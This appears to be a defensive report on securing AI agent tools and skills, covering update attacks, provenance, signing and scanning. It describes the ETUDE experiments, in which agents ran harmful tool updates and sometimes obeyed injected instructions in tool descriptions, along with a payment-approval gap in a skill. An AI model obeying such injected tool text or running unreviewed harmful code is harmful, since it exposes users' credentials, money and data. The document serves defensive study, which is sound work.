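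Zhu and Wang tested a small reference version on 40 invented cases, 32 of them unsafe, and it gave the right answer in all 40. A version that checked only the skill itself let through 26 of the unsafe cases, and one that checked every dependency, but only when the skill loaded, let through 20. Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the program, and they warn against reading the numbers as detection rates. The comparison still helps show why the time of the check matters, because a dependency can change between loading and use.

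Zhu and Wang acknowledge three gaps in ClosureBound. It does not detect malice already present when the user approved the skill, and it does not cover dependencies that the search fails to find. It can also miss a change on a remote server, because a "stable URL does not prove an unchanged backend."

The search for dependencies is likely to be the hardest part in practice. Zhu and Wang examined 549 public skills from Anthropic and OpenAI, of which 526 came with additional files. Only 21 of the 526 named all of those files in their main instructions, and 67 skills linked to files outside their own folder. The skill format does not require a dedicated field for dependencies, and none of the skills listed them in one. A system that refuses any skill with a dependency it cannot identify would probably refuse many legitimate skills.

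A simpler option for a skill like AIR's is for the retailer to save a copy of the linked page in the skill's folder, have the agent read that copy, and block the live address. The file hash then covers the page's instructions too, although the retailer becomes responsible for updating the copy.

No such copy exists for a remote tool. The shipping firm would have to supply evidence of which code its server is running, and the retailer would have to trust the source of that evidence. Zhu and Wang suggest matching the evidence to the risk. A skill that only reads documentation might need no more than a fixed address and a version number for the data format, while a payment service would have to prove which software it runs. Without such proof, the retailer can only watch how the tool behaves. For example, the retailer could regularly look up a few duty rates it already knows. This would expose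 wrong answers but would not reveal whether the server keeps a copy of every query.

### When a publisher's account changes hands

A new owner can take over a tool without changing anything the retailer has recorded. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found an easy way to do this. The registries skills.sh and SkillsDirectory list skills but leave the files on GitHub. If a developer renames their GitHub account, the old name can become available, and a stranger who registers it may be able to publish different files at the address the registry still lists.

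The researchers found 121 skills that pointed to seven repositories with this weakness. Most had few users. Those on skills.sh, which publishes download figures, had a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032. The researchers registered the vulnerable account names to keep attackers out, and they do not report any earlier hijackings. GitHub retires the names of some heavily used repositories, so mainly less popular ones are at risk.

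ClawHub stores the skills itself, which reduces this risk. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that the other registries do the same and keep snapshots that nobody can alter. With a snapshot, a new owner could still publish an update but could not replace the version the retailer approved.

A takeover can also look like a normal handover. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites event-stream, a popular npm package whose new maintainer added code to steal cryptocurrency, and XZ Utils, a Linux compression library where a maintainer spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor. Checking that the update came from the current maintainer would not have helped in either case. A change of owner is therefore a reason to review the next update more closely, even if the account name and signing key are the same.

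### ETUDE: seven agent frameworks and one harmful update

Kan and colleagues tested what seven agent frameworks do when an approved tool receives a harmful update. They call the attack ETUDE, short for Exploiting Tool Updates for Direct Execution. The frameworks were Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose.

The main test used a tool that tidies text, for example by removing spaces at the ends of lines. The first version did only that. The update kept the same name, description and input format and still tidied the text correctly, but its code also did one of three things that the user had not requested:

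- It sent a file of invented passwords to a server that the researchers controlled.
- It placed an order through a test service.
- It overwrote a research note with text chosen in advance.

The researchers counted an attack as successful only if they could confirm it from the receiving server, the test service or the altered note. They scored the user's own task separately, by checking whether the agent's reply contained the complete tidied text.

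For comparison, they also put the harm in the tool's description, as an instruction telling the model to make an additional call. They tried both kinds of attack at first approval and in a later update. The researchers added their own automatic code reviewer, which examined each tool before first use but did not check updates. Every framework ran on the same language model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

| | Harmful code | Harmful text in the description |
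|---|---|---|
| Present at first approval | 0% | 2.9% |
| Added by an update | 100% | 20.2% |

Each cell covers 2,100 planned tasks. The figures in the top row are low because the reviewer stopped every tool with harmful code, and most of those with harmful text, before they ran. In the bottom row, the reviewer had approved a clean first version and did not review the second. ETUDE then succeeded in 2,098 of the 2,100 tasks, which the paper rounds to 100%, and the agents completed 99.6% of the users' tasks.

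The text attack succeeds less often than ETUDE (20.2% against 100%) because it works only if the model makes a second call and fills it in correctly. With ETUDE, the harmful code runs as part of the call that the user's task already requires. Of the 2,060 text-attack tasks that ran, 1,440 had no second call. In another 196, the model overwrote the research note with the wrong text, which the researchers counted as a failure. The user loses the note either way, and counting those cases as successes would raise the rate to 29.5%.

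The results of the text attack depended heavily on the framework. With the same model and instruction, the agent made the additional call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code and in none of 300 in OpenCode. Kan and colleagues think that each framework's own prompts may affect whether the model treats the instruction as a normal part of using the tool. The 20.2% is therefore an average of very different results, and it could change a lot with other models or prompts.

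In further experiments across four model settings and all seven frameworks, ETUDE succeeded 96.4% of the time on average and never less than 80%. It also worked with two other tools, one that calculates statistics from tables and one that creates calendar files. Some attempts with the statistics tool failed because the model passed it badly formatted data, which stopped the tool before it could do its normal work or the harmful step. Over all the experiments, 97.6% of attacks succeeded and the agents completed 95.9% of the normal tasks.

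The test design partly explains this high rate, because a harmful step will nearly always happen once a framework runs the program that contains it. It is more informative that all seven frameworks let the updated code run under the permissions saved for the old version. Some asked for confirmation of individual calls, which the test software gave, but a person who approves a call to tidy some text has not examined the code behind it. The researchers wrote the tools, chose the permissions and assumed an attacker who controls the tool's releases, so their figures do not show how often real publishers release harmful updates, or how much harm an update could do with narrower permissions.

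### Three ways to check an update

Kan and colleagues then tested three checks that a company could apply to each update.

TLSH is a hash that gives similar values for similar files, so software can measure the distance d between two versions. The check accepts an update if d is below a chosen threshold t and rejects it otherwise. The researchers compared the three harmful updates with 40 legitimate ones. Half of the legitimate updates were small edits, and half added new functions.

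| Threshold | Harmful updates rejected | Legitimate updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| t = 145 | 3 of 3 | 22 of 40 |
| t = 233 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 40 |

No threshold separated the legitimate updates from the attacks. The stricter setting rejected 22 legitimate updates, including every one that added a function. Past updates to public MCP servers from Amazon Web Services and GitHub showed the same problem, since any threshold loose enough to accept the largest of them would also have accepted all three attacks. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its danger, as with the harmful update to postmark-mcp, which added one line.

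The researchers next had their automatic reviewer examine the code of updates as well as new tools. When the code was readable, it rejected 98.3% of the harmful updates and accepted all 100 legitimate versions used as a control. Publishers sometimes obfuscate their code, or make it hard to read, often to protect trade secrets. With obfuscated code, the reviewer rejected only 6.7% of the harmful updates, and 85.0% of the attacks succeeded.

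The retailer could refuse code that it cannot read. NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector came close to this policy in a smaller test, rejecting all three obfuscated attacks but also all 20 obfuscated legitimate updates. Refusing unreadable code seems reasonable for a tariff lookup, which contains little that needs hiding. A company that depends on a supplier's proprietary software may not have that choice.

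The last check ran each tool in a sandbox, recorded what it did and raised an alert if the tool went beyond its stated function. It caught the harmful behaviour in all 30 runs of updated tools, including obfuscated ones, and raised no false alarms in 30 runs of the original versions. However, it missed a variant that did harm only in normal use, outside the sandbox. Another variant did harm only on certain inputs, and the check caught it only when the test included one of them.

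More test runs would cover more situations but take more time. In a separate test with long documents, an isolated run took 113 seconds on average, compared with 18 seconds for a code review in an earlier experiment. Model fees were under one cent for either. The time and fees are small for a tool updated monthly, but they matter more to a registry that checks thousands of tools. The delay also matters more to an agent that needs an answer in the middle of a task.

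These results are the strongest argument against basing approval on behaviour alone. A test shows what a tool did under certain conditions, but the tool may behave differently in its next version or on its next input. Kan and colleagues conclude that approval should apply to the exact code that someone reviewed, including its dependencies, and that any change should cancel the approval until a new review. They would also add signed statements about who built the code and limits on what it can do while it runs.

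### Pinning a version

Pinning means fixing a tool to one exact version, so that a new release has no effect until someone accepts it. Pinning to a hash is safer than pinning to a version number, which is only a label, and the pin should also cover the tool's dependencies. Pinning would have protected users of postmark-mcp 1.0.15 and stopped all the ETUDE updates. But as Kan and colleagues point out, it also stops legitimate maintenance until someone approves the new release.

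INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) lists Cursor versions 1.2.4 and below as vulnerable, so a company that pinned Cursor at 1.2.4 would have kept the flaw for as long as it kept the pin. Cursor is a host program rather than a tool, but pinning a tariff tool would likewise preserve a bug that exposes the retailer's login.

A common compromise is to wait a fixed time before accepting an update, in the hope that someone else will discover a problem first. Suppose the retailer waits two weeks. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed postmark-mcp as malicious on September 26, nine days after the harmful release, so the retailer would have seen the warning in time. But the corrected version of Cursor came out on July 29 and Check Point published the details of the attack on August 5, so the same wait would have left the retailer running the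 flawed version for a week after attackers could read how to exploit it.

An exception for security fixes would help only if the retailer could recognise them. Charikov and colleagues note that Cursor's release notes did not specifically mention the vulnerability. An attacker can also easily describe a harmful update as an urgent fix. The retailer therefore needs a source other than the publisher's announcement, such as a public vulnerability database, and someone who can review an important update within hours instead of weeks.

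Whoever reviews a changed tool should compare the new version with the last one that received a full review, not just with the previous release. *MCP-38* warns of gradual drift, in which a series of small changes that each look harmless turns a good tool into a malicious one.

During the review, the retailer may have to choose between using an old version with a known flaw, using a new one that nobody has examined, and switching the tool off. The purchasing agent can manage without automatic tariff lookups for a day if an employee looks up the duty on mugs by hand. Switching off a tool would be much harder for a company whose agents send all its invoices through a single email tool.

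## Tracing a tool from its publisher through the registry to the agent

Pinning ties the retailer's approval to one exact file, but the retailer still has to know where that file came from. A tool's provenance is the record of its origin and of everyone who handled it. Suppose the freight agent offers the tariff tool as a package for the retailer to install. The publisher's developers wrote the source code, and a build service turned it into the package. The publisher listed the package in a registry, a marketplace copied the listing, and the freight agent found it there. Someone could swap or alter the tool at any of these points.

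| Link | Who signs what | What the next party can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Often nobody, but each saved version (a commit) has its own hash | The build service is using exactly that commit |
| Build | The build service signs a statement with the package's hash, the repository and the commit | The package has that hash and came from the expected repository |
| Certificate | A certificate authority signs a link between the signing key and the build workflow | The signature belongs to the expected workflow |
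| Public log | The log's operator signs one hash that covers every entry | The signature is on public record, with a time |
| Registry entry | Nobody signs the tool, but the publisher proves control of a name | The entry's name belongs to the account or domain behind it |
| Secondary catalogue | It varies; Docker signs the packages that it builds itself | The catalogue's signature, if there is one |
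| Sharing agent | Usually nobody | Whatever evidence the agent passes on |

The receiving agent comes last. It can repeat all the earlier checks, provided that the evidence reaches it.

### From source code to a signed package

When the publisher releases version 1.4.0 of the tariff tool, an automated workflow on GitHub's computers takes one commit, builds the package and uploads it to npm. The workflow also produces an attestation, which is a signed statement about a piece of software. Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* divides an attestation into a subject, which is the software it concerns, and a predicate, which contains the claims about that software. Much simplified, the tariff tool's attestation might look like this:

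```json
{
  "subject": { "name": "tariff-lookup-1.4.0.tgz", "sha256": "9f2c..." },
  "predicate": {
    "builder": "GitHub-hosted runner",
    "repository": "tariff-publisher/tariff-lookup",
    "commit": "7bd1...",
    "workflow": "release.yml"
  }
}
```

The layout follows in-toto, a common format for such statements. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the predicate can also include the build instructions, their settings and the hashes of the tool's dependencies. The hash in the subject ties these claims to one exact file.

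Whether to believe the claims depends on who made them and how easily someone could have interfered. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a standard that grades this. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels:

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance exists, perhaps unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
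| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the publisher's own build steps | Tampering during the build |

At level 2, a developer who can influence the workflow can corrupt the build, so the retailer must trust every such developer. At level 3, the retailer trusts the build service instead (SLSA, 2026).

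The build service needs a key to sign with. Publishers can lose long-lived keys, and thieves can copy them, so many projects use Sigstore, a free service that ties signatures to identities. Sigstore describes a process that would work like this for the tariff tool:

1. The signing software creates a new pair of keys in memory.
2. It obtains an identity token from GitHub, which confirms which repository and workflow are running.
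3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity. The certificate is valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.
4. The software signs the attestation and destroys the private key.
5. It sends the hash, the public key and the signature to Rekor, a public log, which adds a time to the entry.

Nobody can steal the private key later, because it no longer exists. The certificate expires long before the purchasing agent sees the package, so the time in the log must show that the package was signed while the certificate was valid. But an attacker who gets the identity token during a build can obtain a genuine certificate.

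### How a public log proves that it contains an entry

Rekor would be of little use if the retailer had to download the whole log to find one entry. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left, makes this unnecessary. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                   root
             /              \
         h1234              h5678
        /     \            /     \
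      h12     h34        h56     h78
      / \     / \        / \     / \
     h1 h2   h3 h4      h5 h6   h7 h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of the third entry, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together, and so on up to the root. Suppose the tariff tool's signature is the third entry. The retailer's software computes h3 itself and asks the log for three other hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. It then calculates

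h34 = H(h3, h4)
h1234 = H(h12, h34)
root = H(h1234, h5678)

and compares the result with the root that the log's operator has signed. If the two match, the entry is in the log. An attacker could fake a match for a missing entry only by finding different data with the same hash.

Each additional hash doubles the number of entries a proof can cover. Three hashes are enough for 8 entries, and 20 are enough for a million, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, a proof for a million entries takes 640 bytes. The freight agent could send it with the tool, and the retailer could check it without contacting the log.

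The proof depends on everyone seeing the same root. A dishonest operator could show the retailer one version of the log and everyone else another, so independent monitors need to compare the signed roots and check that each new version of the log only adds to the old one. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that the log must be monitored to remain trustworthy over the long term, and that Rekor's operator could forge timestamps more easily over short periods. The operator signs each root, so it cannot later deny having issued it.

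An entry also shows only that someone signed the tool. If an attacker signs a harmful version in the publisher's name, the log records that signature too. Sigstore tells publishers to watch the log for signatures under their identity that they did not make, but they may find one only after the harmful version is in use.

### What the official MCP Registry checks

The maintainers of MCP launched an official registry in September 2025. Publishers use it to keep "self-reported information" about their servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It was still in preview in late November 2026. The registry stores descriptions of servers but none of their code, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. The tariff tool's entry would give its name, its version, instructions for starting it, and the place to get it, such as an npm package or the address of a remote server.

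The registry mainly checks whether a publisher may use a name. A publisher who logs in with a GitHub account may use only names that begin with `io.github.` followed by the account's name. To use a name based on a web domain, the publisher creates a key pair, puts the public key in the domain's settings or in a file on its website, and signs the login with the private key. To use a GitHub organisation's name, the publisher must be one of the organisation's owners. Model Context Protocol notes that membership used to be enough, so any member could have overwritten the organisation's entries.

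A second check links the server's name to its package. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* requires an npm package to contain the server's registry name in its settings file, and has similar rules for other package types. This prevents people from listing a package they don't control as their own server.

Both checks would have let through the email tool postmark-mcp, whose developer owned the package and could have registered it under a personal GitHub account. The entry's name would then have begun with that account's name instead of Postmark's domain. An agent expecting Postmark's domain could have detected the difference, but one that took the first search result for "postmark" would not have. SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries* points out that look-alike names also remain a problem. An attacker who registers a domain one letter different from the real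 one legitimately owns it, so the registry will verify the attacker's ownership.

The registry does not let publishers alter the details of a published version, according to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but the package that an entry points to may still change. SafeDep shows the entry for its own security tool, which identifies a container image (a package containing a program and the software it needs to run) by the version label `v1.12.16`, with no hash. Whoever controls the image can usually move such a label to a different image. The registry accepts image hashes in place of labels but does not require them. It does require a SHA-256 hash for MCPB files, a type of bundle that publishers host themselves, but leaves it to the installing software to check the file against that hash.

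The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry leaves scanning for harmful code to npm and similar package registries, and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware when they find it but keep servers that have security vulnerabilities. A removed entry normally stays readable with its status set to "deleted", so an agent that follows an old link has to check the status as well as the name.

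The maintainers expect agents' host programs to use a marketplace that has made its own selection, and did not design the registry for those programs to read directly. But a freight agent can still send the retailer a link to the original registry entry, and the retailer would then miss any checks that a marketplace adds.

### Docker's pinned builds and ToolHive's identity checks

How much a secondary catalogue adds depends on who runs it. To appear in GitHub's catalogue, publishers register with the official registry and then email GitHub, according to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*. Docker, which makes container software, and Stacklok, the security company behind the server manager ToolHive, use cryptography to check different things.

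Docker builds many of the servers in its catalogue itself and ties each one to a specific commit, because a branch name or even a version label can later point to different code (Docker, 2025). It signs the image and includes the commit's hash in the image's description. A program looks for newer commits every night and proposes each update as a separate change for review. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, examine the new code and rate the risk. A critical finding blocks the update, and humans make the final decision.

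Harmful code might contain instructions aimed at the AI reviewers, so Docker runs the reviewers in a container with no direct internet access and no passwords. They can read the code but not change it, and Docker keeps only a report and a list of labels from their output. By December 2025, they had found logic errors with security implications but nothing malicious. Docker plans to approve most updates automatically. It would then rely heavily on the AI reviewers, and the reviewer in the ETUDE experiments caught nearly all harmful updates with readable code but few with obfuscated code.

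ToolHive checks images that other people built. Its catalogue lists what a genuine image's attestation should contain. For GitHub's MCP server, this is the source repository, the workflow file, the type of machine that ran the build and the authority that issued the identity token. ToolHive finds the image's attestation, verifies the signature and compares these details with the catalogue entry. An attacker could upload an image with the same name and a valid signature, but the signature would identify a different repository or workflow.

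By default, ToolHive warns when the check fails and starts the server anyway. A person at a keyboard might read the warning, but a purchasing agent that works overnight needs the strict setting, which refuses to start the server.

| | Docker | ToolHive |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the image | Docker, for the servers it builds | The publisher |
| What the check ties the image to | An exact commit | An expected repository and workflow |
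| Who examines new code | AI agents and Docker's staff | The catalogue's curators choose the servers, but the image check does not examine code |
| If an attacker corrupts the publisher's build service | Docker's separate build should be unaffected | The check can pass |
| If a harmful commit reaches the publisher's main branch | The reviewers have to catch it | The check passes |

### The last step, from agent to agent

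The freight agent does not need to be trustworthy for the retailer to check where the tariff tool came from. It only has to pass on enough for the retailer to repeat the checks:

- the tool's full registry name and exact version
- the file, or an address for it, with its SHA-256 hash
- the attestation with its signature, certificate and log proof, or a place to fetch them
- the same evidence for any package or skill that the tool loads when it runs

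The retailer's software then hashes the file, compares the result with the attestation, and verifies the signature, the certificate and the log proof. Any change the freight agent has made to the package, even an honest bug fix, will make verification fail, so the agent would have to publish a repaired copy as a new tool under its own name.

The retailer must have a source other than the freight agent for the public keys of Sigstore and its log, and for the repository and workflow that the genuine tool should come from. Otherwise a dishonest freight agent could vouch for its own harmful tool, just as an impostor can supply the key for its own agent card. For a tool that the retailer has never heard of, the hardest part is finding a trustworthy source that identifies the right repository. A catalogue such as ToolHive's can list the repository, but only for tools that its curators have already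 looked at.

Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues (2026), in *WebAgents*, built a working version of this kind of handover. A creator signs a package of instructions, workflow steps and tool requirements, which anyone may host. The recipient's software determines whether to run it. It verifies the file hashes and the signature, then checks that the signing key is on the recipient's list of accepted keys. It checks the package again just before running it and blocks it if anything has changed since the recipient approved it.

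In the researchers' tests, the system blocked all 716 deliberate violations and accepted all 295 harmless runs. With package verification turned off, the system caught only 48.7% of the violations that verification was meant to stop. The researchers chose the violations themselves, so these figures mostly show that the software works as designed. The automatic checks took a median of less than half a second, which is fast enough to run them in the middle of a task. But these packages cannot contain scripts, so they are easier to check than an ordinary skill.

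Checking every dependency of a larger tool could take much longer. SLSA describes a shortcut called a verification summary. A trusted verifier examines all the attestations and publishes one signed result. The purchasing agent would then check only one signature, but it would have to rely on the verifier's judgement.

Even a complete set of evidence may not show the route the tool took. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) observes that most package signing shows who built a package but not which registry distributed it. Of the five package systems it compares, only two address this, and one of those does not enforce the check by default. An agent that passes on a tool also leaves no record in the package. To confirm later that the tariff tool came through the freight agent, the retailer has to keep the freight agent's message, preferably signed.

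**Remote tools.** If the tariff tool runs on the shipping firm's server, a valid attestation for version 1.4.0 does not show that the server is running that version. The retailer can still check that it is connected to the shipping firm's domain and that the tool's definition has a valid signature. In a guest article for VentureBeat, the engineer Nik Kale proposes placing a program between the agent and its tools to stop any tool that connects to an undeclared address. This would work for a server on the retailer's own machines, but the retailer cannot see which connections the shipping firm's server makes.

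**Tools that an agent has just written.** If the freight agent could not find a suitable tool for looking up tariffs, it might write a short script to do it. The script would have no earlier versions, no other users and perhaps no human readers. The shipping firm could sign it with its key, which would show who answers for the script but not that anyone had examined it. The firm could also put the script in a repository and have a hosted service build it, which would produce level 2 provenance within minutes without improving the code. However, the retailer receives the source code itself, so it does not need to check that a finished package matches its source. It can read the whole script or have a reviewer do so, which is more practical with forty lines than with a large package.

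### "Signed, logged and traceable, therefore safe"

It is tempting to treat a tool that passes all these checks as safe. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The signature and the log entry are genuine, so the package came from the named workflow.
2. The workflow ran only what the publisher intended, so the package matches the source code.
3. The source code contains only changes that the publisher's reviewers accepted.
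4. Code that those reviewers accept does no harm.

In an attack on TanStack, a family of popular JavaScript packages, the signatures were genuine but the builds had run an attacker's code. On May 11, 2026, the attacker published 84 harmful versions of 42 packages, in just six minutes according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). SLSA's account of the attack has three steps:

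1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges before anyone had accepted it.
2. This code planted harmful files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the project's release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow ran, it loaded the planted files. They read the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish the harmful versions.

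The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, so a ToolHive-style check of the repository and workflow would have passed. Some reports said the packages had level 3 provenance, but SLSA explains that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. It adds that the isolation required at level 3 would have prevented the cache poisoning. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but its rules explicitly forbid one build from planting files in another's cache.

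Similar cases followed over the next few months. *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Socket, 2026) reports ten harmful versions of one package, all with valid provenance, and *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised package with valid provenance.

In June 2026, attackers took over the GitHub account of an employee at Red Hat, a software company, and added harmful commits outside the normal line of development, where nobody reviewed them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted at least 32 affected packages, with about 80,000 downloads a week between them. The packages' provenance was accurate because Red Hat's workflows had built them from those commits. Version 1.2 of SLSA has a separate set of levels for source code, which record whether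 a change went through review. A retailer that required evidence of review could have refused the packages.

Reviewers who approve every change for a publisher may still be careless or dishonest. The developer of postmark-mcp added the harmful line himself, and could have followed the proper procedures to build and sign that version. Honest publishers also release code with serious mistakes. Provenance doesn't protect against a poisoned description either.

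A package may not match its source if someone has altered the compiler, the program that turns source code into a form the computer can run. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He showed how to make a compiler add a secret password to the login program whenever it compiles that program. The altered compiler also recognises its own source code and adds both tricks to any new compiler it builds. The attacker can then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong, but every new compiler built with the altered one will still contain the tricks.

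If such a compiler were on the machine that builds the tariff tool, the attestation would still give the right commit and workflow. Level 3 would not help, since it keeps builds separate but does not examine the compiler they all use. SLSA makes a related point about GitHub's way of reaching level 3, which requires developers to use a shared workflow, so they still have to trust whoever controls it.

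An independent party can reduce this problem by rebuilding the package from the same source on its own machines and comparing the results. This would expose a poisoned cache like TanStack's. It would also expose a Thompson-style compiler, unless both parties used the same one. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) automated such rebuilds for packages from npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems, public registries for four programming languages. Depending on the registry, between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds matched the published package, even though the researchers ignored differences in things like file dates and documentation. Most mismatches had ordinary causes, such as a different version of a build tool, so a mismatch is a reason to look more closely but weak evidence of an attack.

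Kale compares faith in signed tools with the way people misread website certificates in the early 2000s. A certificate shows that the browser is connected to the domain in the address bar, but not that the domain's owner is honest, so a fraudster with a look-alike domain can get a valid certificate. The comparison is fair, but it also counts in favour of signing, because certificates did make it much harder to read or alter web traffic in transit.

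### What provenance prevents

Without provenance, an attacker who steals a publisher's npm password can upload a harmful version from any computer. On March 31, 2026, an attacker did this to axios, a widely used JavaScript package, through its lead maintainer's account. If users accept only versions that the project's own workflow built, the attacker has to break into that workflow, as the TanStack attacker did. Level 2 provenance also stops attackers from passing off a package as built from a repository they don't control.

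Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, measured the protection from an optional rule in the package manager pnpm, which refuses any version of a package with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier version. In a replay of 12 documented attacks that used stolen credentials, the rule flagged 17 of the 41 harmful versions. It can work only if an earlier version had such evidence, which was true of only 17.5% of attacked npm packages in a wider count.

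The attackers could also have got 15 of those 17 versions past the rule by adding evidence, because pnpm compares the kind of evidence, not the identity in it. A rule that expects one exact identity is harder to satisfy but raises many false alarms. It flagged a change in 75.8% of packages with at least two versions signed using Sigstore's method, largely because the certificates also name the branch or version label. ToolHive's example lists the repository and workflow file but not the branch, which should avoid most of these alarms.

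pnpm's rule also has a cost. It blocked the installation of 1.6% of the most popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones, mostly because a maintainer had published a fix for an older version by hand. A single security fix caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. By comparison, a strict rule to wait one day before installing any new version would have kept out 36 of the 41 harmful ones, with no need for provenance at all.

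Provenance also helps investigators after a harmful version has been published. It identifies the commit and workflow behind that version, so they can look for the change that caused the harm and for other packages from the same workflow. The TanStack workflow runs that published the harmful versions had ended in failure, and SLSA notes that an alert on such runs would have revealed the attack within minutes. The record stays in the log even if the publisher later deletes the package, as the developer of postmark-mcp did. A publisher who knows this has more reason to be careful, at least if the account or domain in the record can be traced to a real person or company.

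Few packages have provenance so far. npm introduced it in 2023, and PyPI, the main registry for Python, followed in 2024. Solarin and colleagues found attestations for the latest version of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro's figures are much higher, at 43% for npm and 40% for PyPI, but the samples favour packages with frequent releases, and a package counts if any of its versions has provenance. Neither study gives a separate figure for MCP servers or skills.

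If agent tools are similar, a retailer that refused every tool without provenance would reject most of the tools other agents offer. It could still require provenance for tools that handle supplier contracts or payments, and ask for a closer review of any other tool that lacks it. If a new version of a tool lacks the provenance that earlier versions had, the retailer should find out why before installing it.

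## Testing whether a tool is safe

Good provenance can show the retailer that the tariff tool is version 1.4.0 from the publisher's own repository, but not what the tool does when the purchasing agent calls it. To find that out, someone has to read the tool's code, run it, or prove properties of it.

### Safe for a task, with certain permissions

Whether a tool is safe depends on what the agent uses it for and what the tool can reach. A script that deletes old files is safe on a disk of temporary data but not on one that holds the retailer's only copies of its contracts. *TRUSS* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2027) calls a skill safe if every action it leads to serves the intended function and has no effect on security beyond what the user intended and authorised. The tariff tool is therefore safe for the retailer if, with the permissions it has there, it looks up duty rates and does nothing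 else that affects security.

Unsafe tools differ in what is wrong with them, and they call for different responses:

- A malicious tool does harm because its author wanted it to. The retailer should reject it and warn others.
- A vulnerable tool has an honest author and a flaw that someone else can exploit. The tariff tool might paste the product code into a system command, so that anyone who can influence the product code can run commands on the retailer's machine. The publisher has to fix it.
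- An over-powerful tool works as described but can do far more than the task requires, such as read every document on the machine to look up one customs code. The retailer can keep it and cut its permissions.

Real tools are often hard to classify as safe or unsafe. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for controlling Roku television devices, written by a known maintainer of OpenClaw. The skill does its job, but it can also take commands over Telegram. This is poorly disclosed, and there is no clear limit on who may send the commands. The ClawHub registry rated the skill suspicious. Another skill uses the user's own login to copy their meeting notes to local files. NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, compared with an average of 22 for clean skills, but the registry rated it clean because its description discloses what it does.

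### Scanning for patterns

The easiest check searches a tool's text for signs of danger without running the tool. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a scanner of this kind for skills.

1. The researchers write a list of search patterns. One matches a command that downloads a program and runs it at once. Another matches code that decodes hidden text and executes the result.
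2. The scanner searches the skill's instructions and scripts for every pattern.
3. Each pattern has a fixed severity, and the skill receives the highest severity among its matches.

Two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand and found 63 of them vulnerable. The patterns caught 91.2% of the vulnerable skills, and 71.4% of the skills they flagged were vulnerable.

Pattern matching ignores context. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined false alarms from Cisco's Skill Scanner, which also relies on patterns. The scanner flagged `re.compile()`, a harmless Python function that prepares a text search, because its rule matched anything called `compile()`. It also treated made-up passwords in test files as real leaks. Even if the scanner caught every malicious skill, at most 1.1% of the skills it flagged were malicious. Attackers can also evade pattern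 matching, for example by assembling a server's address from fragments so that the full address never appears in the file.

### Review by a model

An instruction to summarise the user's login keys and include them in the reply contains no suspicious code, but a language model can recognise what the instruction would do. *Agent Skills in the Wild* therefore gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the full text and scripts of every flagged skill and asked for a verdict and evidence on each type of risk. This raised the share of alarms that were correct from 71.4% to 86.7%, but lowered the share of vulnerable skills caught from 91.2% to 82.5%.

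A model may also give the same skill different verdicts from one run to the next. When the researchers ran the review three times, 94.5% of the skills got the same verdict each time. *Semia* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a reversal involving clawnads, a skill that gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet. Its instructions require a person to approve payments to outsiders, but payments to other agents go through instantly. An attacker can exploit this by messaging the agent to ask for $500 for "my agent account". One model review flagged the missing approval, but a second review of the same text classed the trading as intentional and missed the problem.

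Their auditing tool, Semia, uses the model only as a translator:

1. The model turns the skill's text into a list of simple facts, such as which actions the skill allows, what can trigger them, where data flows and which steps need approval.
2. Ordinary software checks that the facts fit together, turns them back into English and compares the result with the original. If something is missing or wrong, the model tries again.
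3. Fixed rules search the facts for dangerous paths, for example from an outsider's message to a payment with no approval in between.

The third step always gives the same answer for the same facts. On 541 skills that experts had labelled, Semia caught 97.7% of the risky ones, and 84.5% of its alarms were correct. It also found 17 previously unknown critical vulnerabilities, which the OpenClaw registry's maintainers confirmed. Semia can show that a skill has no written approval step, but not that an agent will obey one that exists.

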